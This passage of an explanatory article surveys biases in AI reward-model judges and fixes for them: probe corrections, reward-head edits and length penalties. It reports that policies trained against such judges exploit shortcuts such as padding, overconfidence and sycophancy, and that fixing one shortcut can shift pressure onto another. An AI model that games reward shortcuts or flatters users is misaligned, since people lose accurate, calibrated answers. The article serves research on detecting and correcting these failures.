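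The length probe narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and padded math solutions, both for the older DeBERTa judge, which favored padding, and for newer judges that penalized it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and reply length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31 because the probe removed a penalty on long replies, a change that a developer aiming for zero correlation would have counted as a failure.

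The correction could also help with the bias against expressions of uncertainty, though the right strength varied by judge. The researchers had each judge choose between low, medium and high stated confidence, and correlated its choice with whether it could answer the question. A full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half the correction left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B almost unchanged. The method also reduced the bias related to the order of answer options in three of the five judges.

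The correction couldn't reduce sycophancy without side effects. For example, making judges less likely to favor a user's wrong suggestion could also make them less likely to favor a right one. Fein and colleagues also consider the preference for particular models' styles hard to correct this way, because it is entangled with the content of the reply.

The length probe lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In their statistical test, the researchers treated any loss under five points as acceptable, which is generous because the top five judges on that benchmark are about five points apart. When the corrected judges chose among 64 answers to each math problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

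### Choosing corrections for each dataset

The probe method applies the same correction to every dataset. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares corrections for seven features, including length, confidence, emojis and sycophancy, and chooses among them for each new dataset.

They train a sparse autoencoder in which one coordinate follows each feature. Measured differences between replies, such as word counts, show the coordinate what to follow, and controlled rewrites show which way is "more". They then find the direction C in which hidden states vary with that coordinate, and edit only the reward head:

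new weights = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C.

With λ = 1, the edit removes all of the reward head's weight along C. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that makes the edit as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, they rank the features by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit changes the scores. This ranking requires replies and scores but no preference labels.

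With up to four edits combined, average accuracy for five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict focus on pairs in which style and quality conflict, so a judge that wrongly penalized good style could also score higher on them.

Tests on trained policies are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two policies, one with the original version of a judge and one with the edited version, and Claude Sonnet 5 evaluated the policies' replies.

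| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original judge | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited judge | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original judge | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited judge | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

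The edited judge prevented most or all of the growth in length, and quality was about the same or higher. Sycophancy also fell, although the single probe had not worked well against it. However, the evaluator is also an AI judge, and the test didn't measure factual accuracy or how confident the replies sounded, both of which mattered in another experiment.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

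The most direct fix is to leave the judge alone and subtract points for length while the policy trains. Lamparth and colleagues did this with the reward

judge's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment used Skywork-Llama-8B as the judge and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy. Training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. There were four training runs at each of three length penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowered a reply's score by 4 points.

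| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened replies by a sixth, as intended. It also made the policy more confident and lowered its accuracy on open-ended questions by 15 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and any change in sycophancy wasn't statistically significant. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy.

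Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a fix for one shortcut shifts training pressure onto another. In their explanation, hedging takes words and judges already tend to mark it down, so a length penalty discourages it further. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that greater confidence lowered the accuracy. Shorter replies also leave less room for working out an answer, which could reduce accuracy more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

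The choice of judge also matters, because Skywork-Llama-8B already penalized padded math solutions and may have had little harmful length bias left to remove. The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm that measuring length doesn't reveal. But it used only one judge and one policy, so it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other shortcut feature changed.

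| True quality | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was useful. Developers can tell these causes apart by applying part of the correction. If half of a length penalty improves quality and the full penalty lowers it, the full penalty was too strong. If every partial penalty lowers quality, length was probably a useful signal of quality.

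The definitions count any change in another shortcut as contamination, even a welcome one. For example, if a length penalty also made a policy less sycophantic, the result would be a "contaminated" success. Results with this label need a closer look, because whether the change is a problem depends on its direction.

### Why fixed examples can't separate the outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected judge on an audit distribution, the fixed set of examples in a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such examples can reliably tell a successful fix from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every example.

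Their proof uses a judge whose score is the sum of three features:

score = length + confidence + quality.

Only quality matters, so length and confidence are shortcuts. The fix removes length from the score. In the audit examples, quality, length and confidence are unrelated, and the fix looks perfect because the scores no longer depend on length and nothing else has changed.

But in a real policy's replies, the features can be correlated. Suppose the policy hedges more in longer replies, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The original score rewards both. If the features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the KL penalty is β = 1, training raises average confidence by 1 through the direct reward and lowers it by 0.5 through the reward for length, for a net gain of 0.5. Once the fix removes the reward for length, the gain is the full 1, so the policy becomes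 more confident even though the judge's reward for confidence hasn't changed.

More generally, removing length changes the average of another feature by −1/β times that feature's correlation with length. The table adapts the proof's four starting policies to this example.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
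|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in every row. The rows also share the same judge, fix and audit examples, so their benchmark scores are identical. The outcomes differ because the starting policies differ. The audit examples contain no information about those policies, so a larger benchmark or better labels wouldn't help.

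### What published fixes have measured

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this gap in existing work. One published method fits a curve to the relationship between score and length across a dataset and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 for five judges. But best-of-N selection compares replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer judges penalized length after the fix, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On grade-school math, the accuracy of one judge's selections fell by 3.6 points.

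They also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, but for two of the five it fell only in the researchers' own re-tests. One of those two was the length probe, which still improved results for four of five judges. The papers on another 12 methods reported better quality in a policy's outputs, but not what happened to a stated set of other shortcuts. The papers on the remaining 13 didn't measure how the quality of a policy's outputs changed. None of the 30 methods had enough evidence to certify a successful fix, and no one had measured confidence in a policy's outputs for any of them.

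The methods may have worked, but we can't tell from those 12 papers whether a fix that raised quality left every other shortcut alone or also made the policy overconfident.

The researchers recommend using the corrected judge for best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. Sycophancy is worth measuring because a length penalty could favor it. The researchers studied 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, the length penalty didn't measurably favor such replies in the GRPO experiment.

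They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the overall size of the scores. Halving every score preserves all rankings but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy changes less. A fix can appear to reduce a bias only because it weakened training. This could affect the probe method, since Fein and colleagues found that their corrections generally narrowed the score gap between chosen and rejected replies.

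### What cheaper tests can still do

The impossibility result applies only when the audit examples come from somewhere other than the starting policy. Examples in public benchmarks usually do, but developers can often avoid this by sampling replies from the policy they intend to train. They can then estimate the effect of a fix without training, by reweighting those replies with the earlier formula for the best policy.

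Suppose 60% of a policy's replies are long and hedged and 40% are short and confident. The original judge gives both kinds 1.2, so training leaves the shares alone. A fix for length lowers the hedged replies to 1.0. With β = 0.2, the confident replies gain a factor of exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, relative to the hedged ones, and their share rises to

(0.4 × 2.7) / (0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6) ≈ 64%.

If people or an answer key then grade the same replies, the developer can also estimate the change in quality. A similar calculation worked well for the robot that opened the wrong drawer, but this kind of estimate becomes unreliable when training favors replies that the starting policy rarely produces.

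Tests on fixed examples remain useful for rejecting bad corrections. If a corrected judge still scores padded wrong answers higher than concise right ones, a developer can discard the correction before training a policy with it. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test doesn't show what the policy will do instead of padding.

Even tests on policy outputs cover only the features that someone measures. They also require a trustworthy measure of quality, which is available for trivia and math but not for most open-ended requests. Checking length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Developers therefore also need to search the trained policy's outputs for habits that nobody thought to list.
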